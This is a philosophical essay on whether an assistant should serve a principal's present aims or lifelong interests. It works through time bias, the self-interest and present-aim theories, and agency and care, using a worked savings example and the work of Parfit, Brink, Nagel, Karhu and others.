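# Should an assistant serve a user's present aims or the user's interests over a whole life?

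## What does it mean to serve a person's present aims, or their interests over a whole life?

An assistant is anyone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. The assistant might be a financial adviser, a carer, a secretary or an AI system, whose principal is the user. Assistants have to decide what they are trying to achieve for their principals, and what suits a principal today may not suit the same person at sixty. Philosophers have long debated a one-person version of this problem under the name of prudence, asking how much someone should give up now for the sake of their own later life.

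Mina is 25 and asks an assistant whether to spend her savings over the next few years or keep them. Suppose we can score her well-being in each period of her life. If she spends the money, she scores 9 in youth, 3 in middle age and 3 in old age, for a total of 15. If she keeps it, she scores 5, 6 and 7, for a total of 18. Mina has seen these numbers and believes them, but she still prefers to spend.

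The numbers are stipulated, and they deliberately leave out some familiar complications. They already allow for the chance that Mina dies young or that her investments fail, so the uncertainty of old age can't justify spending the money. The conclusion also doesn't depend much on simply adding the numbers. Some philosophers think a life that gets better is worth more than one with the same goods in the reverse order. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (Brink 2010) describes this view as coherent but doesn't defend it. Mina's life improves if she keeps the money and declines if she spends it, so the view would strengthen the case for keeping it.

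### What counts, and when

Present aims are what the principal wants at the time of action, including what they want about the past and the future. Interests are whatever makes the principal's life go well, which could be pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, or a list of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, depending on which theory of well-being is right. An assistant who switches from serving Mina's present aims to serving her interests over a whole life makes two changes, from desire to well-being and from one time to all times. The assistant could make either change without the other, so there are four possible targets.

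| | Now | All times in her life |
|---|---|---|
| **What Mina wants** | Her desires at 25: spend | Her desires at every age: probably keep |
| **How well things go for Mina** | Her well-being in youth: spend (9 against 5) | Her total well-being: keep (18 against 15) |

The "probably" is there because the numbers measure well-being, not what Mina will want later. If at 50 and 75 she wants to have money in hand about as strongly as she now wants to spend it, then keeping it fulfils more of her desires over her whole life. If her wish at 25 is far stronger than the later ones, spending could fulfil more of her desires over her whole life, although keeping the money would still give her more total well-being.

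With that assumption, the two rows imply the same advice for Mina, and only the columns differ. The rows can also differ, as they can for Kate, a writer in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the best-known modern treatment of these questions. Kate's strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and she often works so hard that she is exhausted and depressed for a time. Suppose that at midnight she asks an assistant to help her with one more chapter. She wants to go on, but if well-being is a matter of how one's life feels from the inside, her well-being at that moment calls for sleep. This conflict does not depend on any later time.

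Kate would be worse off if she cared less about her books, because she would then find her work boring. So the desire that makes her overwork is good for her, even though the overwork itself is bad for her. An assistant that considered only her well-being would have a reason to encourage her to rest, but no reason to weaken her ambition.

Whether Kate's case involves a conflict depends on the theory of well-being. Parfit points out that if a person's good consists in the fulfilment of their desires, Kate may not be doing anything worse for herself when she keeps working. On the widest version of this theory, fulfilling any desire counts as a benefit, and the two rows of the table become nearly the same. The columns still differ, because people's strongest desires change over their lives, and the act that best fulfils someone's present desires may not best fulfil all the desires they will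 ever have. The question of which times to consider therefore remains on any theory of well-being. Brink reaches the same conclusion by starting from temporal neutrality, the view that when a benefit or harm falls within a life has no weight in itself. This view concerns how to distribute goods over a life, so it is compatible with any account of what the goods are. It also applies to concern for other people as readily as to concern for oneself, so an assistant could adopt it as a policy.

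Hardly anyone would defend serving only a person's well-being now. Parfit calls this view the Egoism of the Present and offers a case against its hedonistic form. Someone in agony can endure it for one more minute, after which it will stop for ever, or press a button that will stop it at once but bring it back within a few minutes for fifty years. Anyone who cares only about the quality of the present moment should press the button, and he thinks this is absurd. He also doubts that "me-now" can have interests at all.

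The case matters here because serving a person's present aims is easily mistaken for serving their immediate comfort. A person in agony who is thinking clearly will want, even then, to hold out for the minute, and an assistant that serves their present aims will help them do so. Such an assistant is exactly as far-sighted as its principal, and many principals are fairly far-sighted.

### Reasons that depend on who acts and when

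A reason is agent-relative if its general form must refer back to the person who has it, and agent-neutral otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of phoning a friend. If the reason to call is that it would make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and the caller would have as much reason to phone a stranger if that would produce as much happiness. If the reason is that the call would make *the caller's friend* happy, it is agent-relative.

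An assistant's reasons usually have the second form. "This would help my principal" refers back to whoever is acting, so Mina's adviser has one aim and the adviser in the next office has another. That is enough to make a reason relative to a principal. Hammerton's *Patient-Relativity in Morality* (2016) proposed a separate category for rules in which the identity of the person affected makes a difference. In one of its cases, a man can keep five promises tomorrow only by breaking an equally weighty one tonight. Many people would object if the six promises were to six different colleagues, but would object much less if all six were to the same colleague, who benefits overall. Hammerton's *Relativized Rankings* (2020) withdrew the label, because whether one colleague or six are involved is the same fact from every position and does not give different people different aims. The observation behind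 the label is still a good one, and it bears on Mina, since the person who would lose by keeping the money is also the person who would gain.

The later essay also separates two ideas that the phrase "good for Mina" can blur. One is that an outcome is good for her, which is a fact about her welfare that anyone can recognise. The other is that the outcome is better from a particular agent's standpoint, so that this agent ought to rank it above the alternatives. Her adviser and a passing stranger can agree entirely about what would be good for her even if they ought to do different things about it.

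Reasons can also be relative to times. A rule is time-relative if it gives the same agent different aims at different times. Hammerton borrows John Broome's example of a rule that everyone must spend all available resources on rescuing the miners who are trapped at present, even if this leaves too little to save a larger number later. This rule is agent-neutral because it gives everyone the same aim, but it is time-relative because that aim changes when different miners are trapped. A rule can therefore be relative to persons, to times, or to both. "Do what my principal now wants" is relative to both. An adviser who follows it with one client for thirty years may end up working for the opposite of what the client first asked for. "Do what is best for my principal's life" is relative to the principal but neutral about times.

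### Three theories of what a person has reason to do

Parfit uses these two dimensions to compare three theories. On the self-interest theory, each person has most reason to do what is best for their own life as a whole, and it is irrational for them to do what they believe will be worse for them. On the present-aim theory, a person's reasons depend on what they want or value when they act. The third theory is neutral between persons as well as times. In the version he takes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, reason requires each person to aim at the greatest sum of happiness, no matter whose it is or when it comes.

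| Theory | Special place for the agent? | Special place for the present? | Mina's savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes | Spend |
| Self-interest theory | Yes | No | Keep |
| Neutral between persons and times | No | No | Whatever does most good for everyone, which may mean giving them away |

The self-interest theory lets Mina favour herself over other people, but not herself at 25 over herself at 75. One of the main disputes about prudence is whether this mixed position is stable.

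"Spend" in the first line of the table needs a qualification, because the present-aim theory comes in three versions. The instrumental version counts the desires a person actually has. The deliberative version counts the desires they would have at the time of acting if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly, free from distorting influences. On the critical version, which Parfit favours, some desires are irrational and supply no good reason for acting, and there may be others that a person is irrational to lack. An assistant guided by the instrumental version would carry out a request that rested on a misreading of the pension rules, whereas one guided by the deliberative version would explain the rules first. Mina has the facts and is thinking clearly, so both of these versions give the answer "spend" in her case. The critical version gives that answer only if her preference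 for her own youth is not irrational.

Labels can mean different things in other authors' work. Brink's contrast between prudence, "neutralism" and "presentism" looks like the same trio, but his presentist has reason to promote their own present *interest*. On most theories of well-being, that is closer to the bottom left corner of the first table than to the top left.

None of these theories is about assistants. Under the self-interest theory, taken literally, Mina's adviser should do whatever is best for the adviser. To apply the theories to someone acting on Mina's behalf, we have to replace the agent's own aims or interests with Mina's, and it is not obvious that the arguments for each theory still hold after that change.

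### When the answers coincide

Much of the time an assistant need not choose, because most people, most of the time, strongly want to act in their own interests, as Parfit grants. A present aim can also concern a whole life. Someone who asks an adviser to set up a pension wants, today, that their old age go well, so the adviser who does it serves both their present aim and their lifelong interests. Parfit also allows that the critical version of the present-aim theory might require people to care equally about all the parts of their lives, provided that this need not be their dominant concern. Someone can therefore accept temporal neutrality about their own good and still reject the self-interest theory. Temporal neutrality also has wide appeal. Parfit's *Rationality and Time* (1984) begins by observing that most of those who side with morality against self-interest still think nobody should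 care less about their further future simply because it is further off.

The answers also converge for a more practical reason. Real advisers work from a request rather than a row of numbers for each option, and the person making the request usually knows more than they do about her health, tastes, family and plans. An adviser who cared only about Mina's lifelong interests would still follow her instructions on most days, because they would be the best available evidence of those interests. This reason for deferring to Mina applies only while her instructions remain the best evidence. Deferring to her because the decision is hers is a separate matter, which belongs to the debate about paternalism.

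Some writers go further and make the two theories agree by definition. They define what is best for a person as whatever that person would most want if informed and clear-headed, or they insist that anyone who wants what is worse for themselves cannot be thinking clearly. Parfit objects that this makes the agreement trivial, because one of the theories loses its independent content. He seems right, since relabelling Mina's preference would not change any of her six numbers.

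Two sorts of case remain once these overlaps are set aside. In the first, the principal cares more about something else than about their own life. Parfit imagines choosing a painful death to save several other people, even though refusing would not have left him haunted by remorse and the rest of his life would have been well worth living. An assistant devoted to his interests would try to stop him, while one devoted to his aims would help. Someone who cared equally about every part of their life could make the same choice, so the disagreement is not about time.

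In the other sort of case, the principal is concerned with their own life but cares more about some parts of it than others. Mina would rather have the 9 now than the extra 3 and 4 later. She is not giving anything up for a cause or another person, and she has no false belief for an adviser to correct. If she is making a mistake, it is about how much the later parts of her life should count.

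## Should a person give equal weight to every part of their own life?

Mina cares more about her youth than about her old age, and Henry Sidgwick would have called that a mistake. "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now," he wrote in *The Methods of Ethics*. He meant that nobody has a reason to care more about a moment just because it comes earlier. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, notes that John Rawls agreed with Sidgwick on this, though he disagreed with him about many other things. Rawls thought that rational people have no pure time preference, meaning they never give a later benefit less weight only because it is later. Sidgwick also thought the principle was common sense, but Scheffler thinks he was almost certainly wrong about that, because most people have firm preferences that conflict with it.

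The principle allows much unequal treatment. Mina may give less weight to a pleasure at 75 because she may not live to enjoy it. She may also spend more on the years when money does her the most good. If a month of travel would delight her at 25 and exhaust her at 75, she should travel at 25, and Sidgwick would have agreed. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* compares her to a parent who spends more on a disabled child out of equal concern for both children. Brink also considers the shape of a life, which Sidgwick did not, and says that equal concern for every part could itself be a reason to put the good things late, if that made the whole life better.

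None of this helps Mina justify spending in the case as described. To defend her preference, she has to reject the principle itself.

### The argument from compensation

Equal concern for all times sometimes requires sacrifice, so it needs a justification. Brink finds one in an argument that Robert Nozick used against utilitarianism. Utilitarians accept a loss to one person if it brings a larger gain to someone else. Nozick observed that individuals often put up with pain for their own later benefit, but that society is not a further being who suffers now and benefits later. The person who bears the cost gets nothing back, and it is the only life that person has. What is missing between two people is present within one life, and Brink builds his case on that difference. In outline:

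1. A sacrifice is reasonable if the one who makes it later gets back more than they gave up.
2. When someone gives up a present good for a greater good later in their own life, the one who pays and the one who gains are the same person.
3. So it is reasonable to give up a present good for a greater one later, however much later it comes.

Mina at 25 might object that Mina at 75, not she, will enjoy the money. Brink replies that if we track gains and losses separately for each part of a person, we have no good place to stop dividing. A momentary slice of Mina does not last long enough to act or be repaid. Longer stretches overlap. Her twenties, her years in her first job and the decade around her 25th birthday all include today, so it is unclear which of them has made the sacrifice. He compares the stretches to the strands of a rope, which we can pick out even though the rope is the obvious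 thing to count.

These are good reasons not to treat a period of life as a being with its own interests. They give less support to the claim that a person should seek the greatest total well-being. Someone who thinks the separateness of life's periods matters might want to spread well-being evenly across them, or to make the worst period as good as possible, and Brink grants that these views would also be impartial between times. All three views favor Mina keeping the money, since that gives her the higher total, the more even spread and the better worst period (5 against 3).

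A larger gap in the argument is that compensation answers a complaint of unfairness, and Mina has not made one. She knows she would be compensated and would still rather not make the trade. To get from "this sacrifice would be reasonable" to "refusing it is irrational", Brink needs the further premise that Mina has most reason to pursue her own greatest good over time.

### Reasons that have not arrived yet

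Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) offers another route to neutrality, which Brink and Parfit both discuss. Applied to Mina, it goes like this:

1. At 75, Mina will have a reason to want money in hand.
2. If there will be a reason for something, there is already a reason to promote it.
3. So Mina already has a reason, at 25, to provide for herself at 75.

The second premise is attractive in ordinary cases. Someone flying to Oslo in January has a reason to buy a coat in December, even if December is mild and they don't want one. Nagel thinks people who deny the premise are dissociated from the rest of their lives, because they fail to see the present as just one time among others. To reach full neutrality, he also needs the later reason to count as strongly now as it will then.

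If treating the present as special is a kind of blindness, treating oneself as special may be too, since each of us is just one person among others. Mina's reason to save for her old age would then also be a reason to consider giving the money away. Nagel intended this result, because he was arguing for altruism, but it is a serious problem for defenders of the self-interest theory.

Parfit also doubts that reasons keep their force over time. He imagines that for fifty years his strongest desires are to see Venice saved and to be one of its saviours, and that he pays regularly into a preservation fund. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about the city. If reasons based on desire were timeless, he would still have a reason to pay, and perhaps a strong one. He thinks a person can lose a reason in this way. The example works best against the view that a person's good consists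 in getting what they want. Hedonists can set it aside, because nobody can now improve the quality of a past experience.

### Parfit's attack on the self-interest theory

Parfit wants to replace the self-interest theory with a version of the present-aim theory, and it matters which one. The instrumental version treats desires themselves as beyond criticism, as David Hume did when he said it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. The deliberative version requires only full information and clear thinking, so if someone who met both conditions still preferred the world's destruction, a deliberative theorist would have to call it rational for them to set off a doomsday machine.

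Parfit therefore defends the critical version, on which a desire can be irrational in itself. His best-known example is a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about calendars or about whether he will be the one who suffers. Parfit still thinks he is irrational, because the agony coming on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. So a present-aim theorist does not have to approve of whatever people want, and can even accept temporal neutrality.

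The present-aim theorist denies that concern for one's own life must come first. Parfit thinks that the wish to make a scientific discovery or produce a masterpiece is no less rational than the wish that one's own life go well. To reject this, a self-interest theorist has to explain why self-interest is the supremely rational concern, and Parfit doubts that anyone can.

His second argument is about the structure of the theory. Suppose a moralist asks an egoist why one person's happiness should matter more than another's. The egoist can answer, "I am asking what *I* have reason to do, not what would be best from everyone's point of view." A present-aim theorist can then reply to the egoist, "We are asking what you have reason to do *now*, not what would be best from the point of view of your whole life." The words "I" and "now" each pick out a position from which somebody deliberates. Sidgwick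 saw part of the problem when he wondered why an egoist should not have to explain sacrificing a present pleasure for a greater future one, if a utilitarian has to explain sacrificing one's own happiness for someone else's.

Parfit concludes that the self-interest theory is open to two objections. If reasons cannot be relative to a person, the theory should be replaced by impartial concern for everyone. If they can, he argues, they can also be relative to a time.

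Parfit makes this last claim in a modest and a bold form. The modest claim is that reasons *can* be relative to the time of acting. This refutes the assumption that every reason must be timeless, but it leaves room to argue that Mina's reasons to provide for her old age are timeless. The bold claim is that any reason that is relative to a person *must* also be relative to a time. This would refute the self-interest theory, but it relies heavily on the analogy between "I" and "now", which he says holds only at a formal level. People and times may differ in some way that justifies treating them differently.

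Brink thinks compensation distinguishes a sacrifice for one's later self from a sacrifice for someone else. If Mina gives up something for her later self, she is compensated because she gets the benefit later. If she gives up something for a stranger, she is not compensated unless the stranger returns the favour. This difference is real and people care about it, so it seems enough to clear the self-interest theory of the charge of being arbitrary.

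Parfit was not persuaded. He held that a person's continued existence consists in physical and psychological connections, with no deeper fact behind them. In *Comments* (1986) he argued that on this view compensation between moments of one life is as problematic as compensation between people. (Whether weaker connections justify caring less about the distant future is a question for the later discussion of discounting.)

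### Judging a life from the present

Bernard Williams gave present-aim theorists a slogan, which Parfit quotes: "The correct perspective on one's life is from now." This is clearly true in the sense that Mina has to decide at 25, with the values she has at 25. But her position in time does not settle what she should take into account. Someone who sees a valley from a hill may still care about the whole valley. Williams's remark supports the present-aim theory only if Mina's present concerns also determine how much the rest of her life matters, which is the point in dispute.

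Brink instead compares the person who decides to a government. When a government signs a treaty, the nation acts, even though most of its people are absent, because the government acts on the nation's behalf. In the same way, Mina at 25 can act on behalf of herself over her whole life, even though most of that life is in the past or future.

Brian Hedden takes the opposite approach in *Reasons without Persons* (2015). He defends time-slice rationality, the view that what someone rationally ought to believe or prefer at a given time depends only on their mental states at that time. Their beliefs about what they think and want at other times play the same role as their beliefs about what other people think and want. So Mina has no special reason to save now merely because she will be the one who wants money at 75. She can still have other reasons to save, such as caring now about how her old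 age will go.

Brink's objection that momentary slices cannot act or receive repayment does not obviously apply to Hedden's view. Hedden can agree that it is people who act, because his claim is about which facts determine whether they act rationally. If he is right, defenders of neutrality need to base their case on more than the fact that one person lives through all the years in question.

### Preferring the near and preferring the future

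In *Rationality and Time Bias* (2024), Podgorski describes going to see a long-awaited film. He buys tickets for the first night, although the seats would be better a week later. Afterwards he is a little sad that the experience is behind him, and he envies friends who haven't seen the film yet. Choosing the first night is an example of near bias, a preference for having goods sooner and harms later merely because of when they occur. His sadness is an example of future bias, a preference for having harms in the past and goods in the future, again merely because of their timing.

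Mina may have near bias. If she counts everything after her youth at half its value, spending scores higher, by 12 to 11.5. Parfit imagines someone like this, whom he calls Proximus. Proximus postpones pains even when he knows that waiting will make them much worse. He is thinking clearly and does not wish to be different. The obvious objection is that a pain will hurt just as much when it comes, however distant it is now. Parfit calls this by far the best objection to near bias, but says that a self-interest theorist is not entitled to use it, because somebody else's pain also hurts just as much, and the self-interest theorist thinks it rational to care less about that.

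The self-interest theorist might insist that it obviously matters whose pain it is, but obviously doesn't matter when it comes. Parfit's hospital case is meant to test this. A patient is in hospital for a safe but extremely painful operation, which he must have without an anaesthetic. Afterwards the staff give patients a drug that makes them forget the operation. He wakes up not knowing whether he has had it. The nurse remembers only that he is either a patient who had a ten-hour operation yesterday or one who will have a one-hour operation later today. While she checks, he finds himself hoping that he has already had the ten-hour operation, even though his life would then contain nine more hours of agony.

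Parfit thinks that most people would share this hope and would not consider it irrational. If they are right, timing does matter, at least between past and future. A self-interest theorist who accepts this can no longer dismiss Proximus by claiming that timing never matters.

People dread future pain even when they cannot prevent it. Prisoners who know that they will be tortured this afternoon do not feel as if the torture were already over. This counts against the natural response that it makes sense not to worry about the past because we can't change it. Karhu (2022), in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?*, also reports survey evidence that people remain future-biased when they sincerely believe that they can affect how much pain lies in their past, although the bias is weaker.

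Another response is that near bias makes our lives worse and future bias doesn't, because nobody can move a pain into the past. Parfit replies that an attitude can make us unhappy without being irrational, as grief does. He also thinks that future bias does make our lives worse, because it spoils old age. Someone who enjoyed looking back as much as looking forward would find the end of life much like the beginning, because at both points they would have a whole life to contemplate.

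Brink is willing to call the patient's hope irrational, pointing out that it is unstable. Before entering the hospital, the patient would have preferred the one-hour operation, and after leaving he will prefer it again. He prefers ten hours to one only in between, when the longer operation would be over and the shorter one still to come. Brink compares this to a temptation that looks worthwhile only when it is near. The preference also doesn't extend to other kinds of harm. Someone who fears that he disgraced himself at last night's office party would happily accept a small embarrassment tonight if it meant the disgrace had never happened.

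Brink also objects that the case is unfair because the patient has forgotten the past pain but can dread the future pain. He suspects that the preference would weaken if patients kept their memories. Parfit had already considered a version in which the patient remembers the pain. Either he suffered for five hours yesterday and has finished, or he suffered for two hours and has one more to come. Parfit would still prefer the five hours. This weakens Brink's objection about memory but does not affect his point about instability.

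### Do the two biases stand or fall together?

For a long time, most philosophers held that near bias is irrational but future bias is permissible or even required. Greene, Holcombe and colleagues (2021) call this the traditional hybrid view in *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Event*. In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argued that the view is untenable, and that anyone who rejects near bias should also reject future bias and become neutral about time.

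The case for treating near bias and future bias alike depends on why near bias is thought to be wrong. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* sums up the neutralist's complaint: preferring one cookie now to more later is arbitrary, because it responds to mere distance from the present, and it leaves the person with less pleasure by their own standards. The charge of arbitrariness extends easily to future bias, because if an extra week's delay is only a difference in position in time, so is being past rather than future.

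The objection that a bias leaves a person worse off is harder to apply to future bias, because nobody seems able to act on a preference about the past. But Karhu notes that several philosophers, including Greene, Sullivan and Tom Dougherty, have described situations in which future bias leads to a guaranteed loss when combined with another disposition that looks rational, such as caution about risk.

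Suppose a fair coin decides a patient's treatment on Monday. If it lands heads, she will have four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday. If it lands tails, she will have none on Tuesday and three hours on Thursday. She will not learn the result until Thursday, and a drug will remove her memory of Tuesday. She is cautious, in that she will accept slightly more pain on average to make the worse outcome less bad.

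On Monday a doctor offers to shorten a patient's pain on Thursday by 29 minutes if the coin landed heads, but lengthen it by 30 minutes if it landed tails. The patient accepts because heads is the worse outcome. By Wednesday she no longer cares about Tuesday's pain, and tails is worse for her on Thursday. She therefore accepts the reverse offer, which shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if the coin landed tails and lengthens it by 30 minutes if it landed heads.

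| Total pain in minutes | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No deals | 300 | 180 |
| After Monday's deal | 271 | 210 |
| After both deals | 301 | 181 |

However the coin landed, she suffers a minute more than if she had refused both offers. An equally cautious patient without future bias would have refused the second, because heads is still the worse outcome when Tuesday is counted.

The loss is real, but it takes both future bias and caution to produce it, and the example does not show which is at fault. Someone who is sure that future bias is rational could blame the caution. It is also unclear how much a loss of this kind proves, because almost anyone whose preferences change predictably will sometimes give something up to undo an earlier choice, and not all such changes are irrational.

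### A defence of future bias

The hybrid view would survive if future bias had a justification that did not extend to near bias, and Karhu offers one. He first asks whether people care about what is future by the calendar or what is future in their own lives. Someone might, for example, be about to travel back to the year 1350 tomorrow and suffer ten hours of excruciating pain there. The pain is in the past by the calendar, but Karhu expects the traveller to dread it because it is still to come in the traveller's own life. If he is right, future bias does not depend on whether time really passes, although Parfit and many others thought its rationality might.

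Karhu looks instead at the relation that gives people a self-interested reason to care about themselves at other times, and suggests that it runs in one direction. Suppose someone learns that they will be vaporised tonight, and that by pure chance an exact duplicate will appear in their bed. This sounds almost as bad as dying. Now suppose they learn that it happened last night, and that they are the duplicate. The news is unsettling, but not nearly so bad. Karhu explains the difference by proposing that self-interested concern follows chains of cause and effect forwards, from a person now to the later stages that depend on them, but not backwards.

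He also gives an argument that does not assume future bias. He imagines that surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a new body, producing two people, Lefty and Righty, who both remember the man's life.

1. Before the operation, the original man has full self-interested reason to care about each of them.
2. If one person has full self-interested reason to care about another, he should give the other's self-interested reasons about as much weight as the other should.
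3. Suppose that this sort of concern ran both ways. Lefty would then have full reason to care about the original man, and so should care about Righty's pain about as much as the original man should, which is as much as about his own.
4. But it is absurd to ask Lefty, on purely self-interested grounds, to mind Righty's pain as much as his own. So the concern does not run both ways.

The argument is ingenious, but it depends on intuitions about a situation that nobody has been in. Karhu admits that the second premise is open to challenge, and a neutralist who finds future bias arbitrary may prefer to reject that premise. In its strictest form, the proposal also implies that past experiences have no self-interested importance. That goes further than most people's attitudes. Studies that Karhu cites find that people give past pleasures less weight but don't ignore them.

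Even so, Karhu has given the hybrid view a rationale it lacked. Mina at 30 and Mina at 75 both depend on what Mina is at 25, so this forward-looking relation gives her a reason to care about both and does not by itself favour the nearer one. She could then be right to feel relief when a pain is over and still be wrong to neglect her old age.

Philosophers still disagree. *No tears for spilt milk*, a doctoral thesis from St Andrews, also rejects near bias and defends future bias, partly because we can control the future but not the past. In *Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias*, Latham, Miller and Norton question the assumption that the two biases have different explanations, which was one reason it seemed natural to judge them differently.

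Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the major arguments on both sides. He suggests starting with a simpler case, a man called Garfield who minds pain more on Mondays than on other days, whether the Monday is past or future. Garfield seems plainly irrational, but the usual objections to near bias and future bias often do not apply to him, because his preferences do not shift as time passes. An objection that explained what is wrong with Garfield would probably apply to every kind of time bias. Podgorski thinks the case against time bias may depend on the case against Garfield's preferences.

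### Where this leaves someone choosing for themselves

Hardly anyone would defend Mina's choice to spend if she made it because she had forgotten about old age or wrongly believed that the state would provide for her. Even Hume allowed that a desire can be unreasonable when it rests on a false belief. No one in this debate objects if she discounts for the chance of an early death, or travels while she is fit enough to enjoy it. If she wanted to spend the money on a cause she valued more than her own comfort, her choice would conflict only with the self-interest theory, whose claim that one's own good must come first looks like its weakest part.

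Mina's actual preference for the nearer years is harder to assess. Most philosophers who reject near bias would call her irrational, but they disagree about why. If the reason is that timing never matters in itself, then the patient in the hospital is also irrational to hope that his ten hours are behind him. If timing matters in some ways but not others, someone has to explain why distance in the future doesn't matter. Karhu's proposal is an explanation of this kind, but it is new and contested. Parfit thought in 1984 that it might well be irrational to care less about one's further future, but that nobody could be sure until they knew why, and this still seems true of Mina's case.

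## Do those reasons carry over to someone who acts on the person's behalf?

Suppose Mina takes her question to a financial adviser. The arguments about prudence concern her own reasons, not the adviser's. The adviser won't enjoy the spending at 25 or feel the lack of money at 75, so any reason the adviser has to favour one over the other must come from Mina. It could do so in at least three ways, which have different implications for how to weigh her present against her future.

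### Three sources of an assistant's reasons

On the simplest view, the adviser inherits Mina's reasons. If she has a reason to visit her sister, the adviser has a reason to help her get there. The choice between present aims and interests over a whole life then has the same answer for both of them. Every argument from the debate about prudence applies to the adviser too, and is just as disputed.

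Inheriting Mina's reasons is different from deferring to her. If near bias is irrational, her preference for her youth gives her no reason to spend, so the adviser inherits no such reason from her. This is a demanding approach for a financial adviser, who must decide whether Parfit was right before advising her.

A second possibility is that the adviser's reasons come from Mina's good, because the adviser cares about her or has taken on a job that involves acting as if they did. Stephen Darwall's *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002) defines what is good for a person as what anyone ought to want for that person's own sake, insofar as they care about that person. Most accounts instead start with what is good for people and then describe care as wanting it for them. Darwall also separates a person's welfare from what the person values. Kate the novelist may have excellent reasons to finish her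 chapter at midnight, but someone thinking only of Kate's sake might still want her to sleep.

Darwall's carer cares about a person, so a friend who cares about Mina cares about someone who is 25 now and will one day be 75. This suggests temporal neutrality but doesn't prove it, because Darwall's definition leaves open how a caring person would weigh the near years against the far ones. Neutrality still looks like the natural starting point, though someone could insist that a good friend would share Mina's impatience. A parent who saved less for a child's fifties than for her thirties, just because the fifties are further off, would be caring about her in an odd way.

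The third source is Mina's will. On this view, the adviser should sell the shares because Mina told them to sell, whether or not selling is good for her. Agency law works largely like this. Under the *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US rules, an agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent must follow lawful instructions within the scope of the job, and the principal can revoke the agent's authority. That authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants when the agent decides how to act, which may differ from what the principal wanted when they signed the contract.

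Authority therefore gives the present a special place without giving it more weight. Only Mina at 25, not Mina at 75, can give instructions today. Similarly, a civil servant follows the current minister rather than the next one, but nobody concludes from this that the next minister's term matters less.

Authority also applies to what Mina decides, which is narrower than what she wants. She may want a holiday all afternoon without telling anyone to book it. And she can use her authority to tell an adviser to look after her whole life.

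### Compensation when someone else decides

Brink's argument from compensation requires that the person who makes the sacrifice also receives the benefit, and this is still true when an adviser acts for that person. If Mina keeps the money, she gives up 4 points of well-being in youth and gains 7 later, while the adviser neither loses nor gains. Nozick's complaint would apply if the adviser moved Mina's savings into another client's account, but not if the adviser moved them into her pension.

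In one respect the argument is stronger for an adviser who acts out of care for Mina than it was for Mina herself. She could deny Brink's further premise, that she has most reason to pursue her own greatest good, but the adviser can't reasonably deny the corresponding premise, because the adviser's purpose is to serve her good.

Compensation shows that the trade is fair to Mina, but an adviser may still have no right to make it for her. A surgeon who removes a patient's appendix without consent may leave the patient better off over a lifetime. The patient who bears the pain also enjoys the better health, but still has a serious complaint. So compensation supports advising Mina to keep the money, but not withholding it against her will.

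Nagel thought that a person's future reasons already count. Whether Mina's count for her adviser also depends on the source of the adviser's reasons. Her future reasons seem to count for an adviser who cares about her, since it already matters that she will need money at 75, but mostly not for one who acts on her authority. Suppose the second adviser can tell that Mina will ask them next spring to sell her flat. They can't sell it today, because she hasn't asked yet. At most, they have a reason not to make the sale harder in the meantime.

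### Can an assistant favour one person but not one time?

An adviser who serves Mina's lifelong good favours her over every stranger, but doesn't favour Mina today over Mina at 75. This looks like the mixed position that Parfit attacked in the self-interest theory.

The adviser has an answer that Parfit's egoist lacked. The adviser's partiality towards Mina comes from something that happened between them, such as a contract, a promise or a friendship, and not from the position the adviser deliberates from. If a man promises his dying sister that he will look after her son, his reason is relative to him, since nobody else made the promise, but it isn't relative to any particular time in the boy's life. He wouldn't keep his word any better by favouring the boy's next few weeks. Parfit's claim that any reason relative to a person must also be relative to a time looks false of promises like this.

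Parfit could reply that he was discussing rationality, and that the uncle's reason is moral. That may save the claim about egoists, but it doesn't help much with assistants, whose reasons for serving one person are usually moral, like the uncle's.

The objection does return for an adviser who justifies ignoring everyone else's needs by saying "I work for Mina, and I do what she tells me," but then ignores what she is telling them now for the sake of what they expect her to say at 75. The authority that explains why Mina comes before strangers belongs to her at the time she uses it, so it can't also explain why her later wishes come before her present ones. The adviser has to defend that ranking by appealing to care for her.

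### The view from outside

Adam Smith thought an outsider is well placed to judge trade-offs over time. In the 1790 edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* he describes an impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker who is sympathetic but has no stake in the matter. The spectator approves of the prudence of someone who gives up ease now for greater ease later, because he doesn't feel that person's tiredness or appetites and so sees their present and their likely future "nearly at the same distance".

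Mina's adviser is in much the same position. If near bias is a distortion caused by being too close to the present, the adviser is already free of it, and it would be strange to adopt it deliberately.

The obvious reply is that a representative, unlike a spectator, has to take up the person's point of view, including their sense of what is urgent. Suppose Mina asks someone to sell her car, and she would rather have £5,000 this week than £5,500 in the autumn. An agent who holds out until the autumn because an impartial onlooker would wait has failed to represent her.

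This seems right about authority, because the agent is there to carry out Mina's decision. It is less clearly right about care. But Smith's spectator is sympathetic, and for Smith, sympathy means imagining oneself in the other person's place. If that includes feeling Mina's impatience, the spectator may not be neutral.

### Hare's puzzle

Hare (2013), in *Time*, develops a worry of this kind about future bias with the example of a father whose daughter needs her wisdom teeth out. She was scheduled for either a more painful operation on Wednesday, under a weak anaesthetic, or a less painful operation on Thursday, under a stronger anaesthetic. Both operations are safe and have the same after-effects. It is now Thursday morning, and the father doesn't know which operation she was scheduled for.

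Hare expects that if she is asleep in front of him, he will hope she had the worse operation on Wednesday, because then it is over. If she is at a remote monastery and he won't hear from her for two months, he will hope for the Thursday operation, because then she suffers less overall. Distance shifts his concern from her predicament to her life as a whole.

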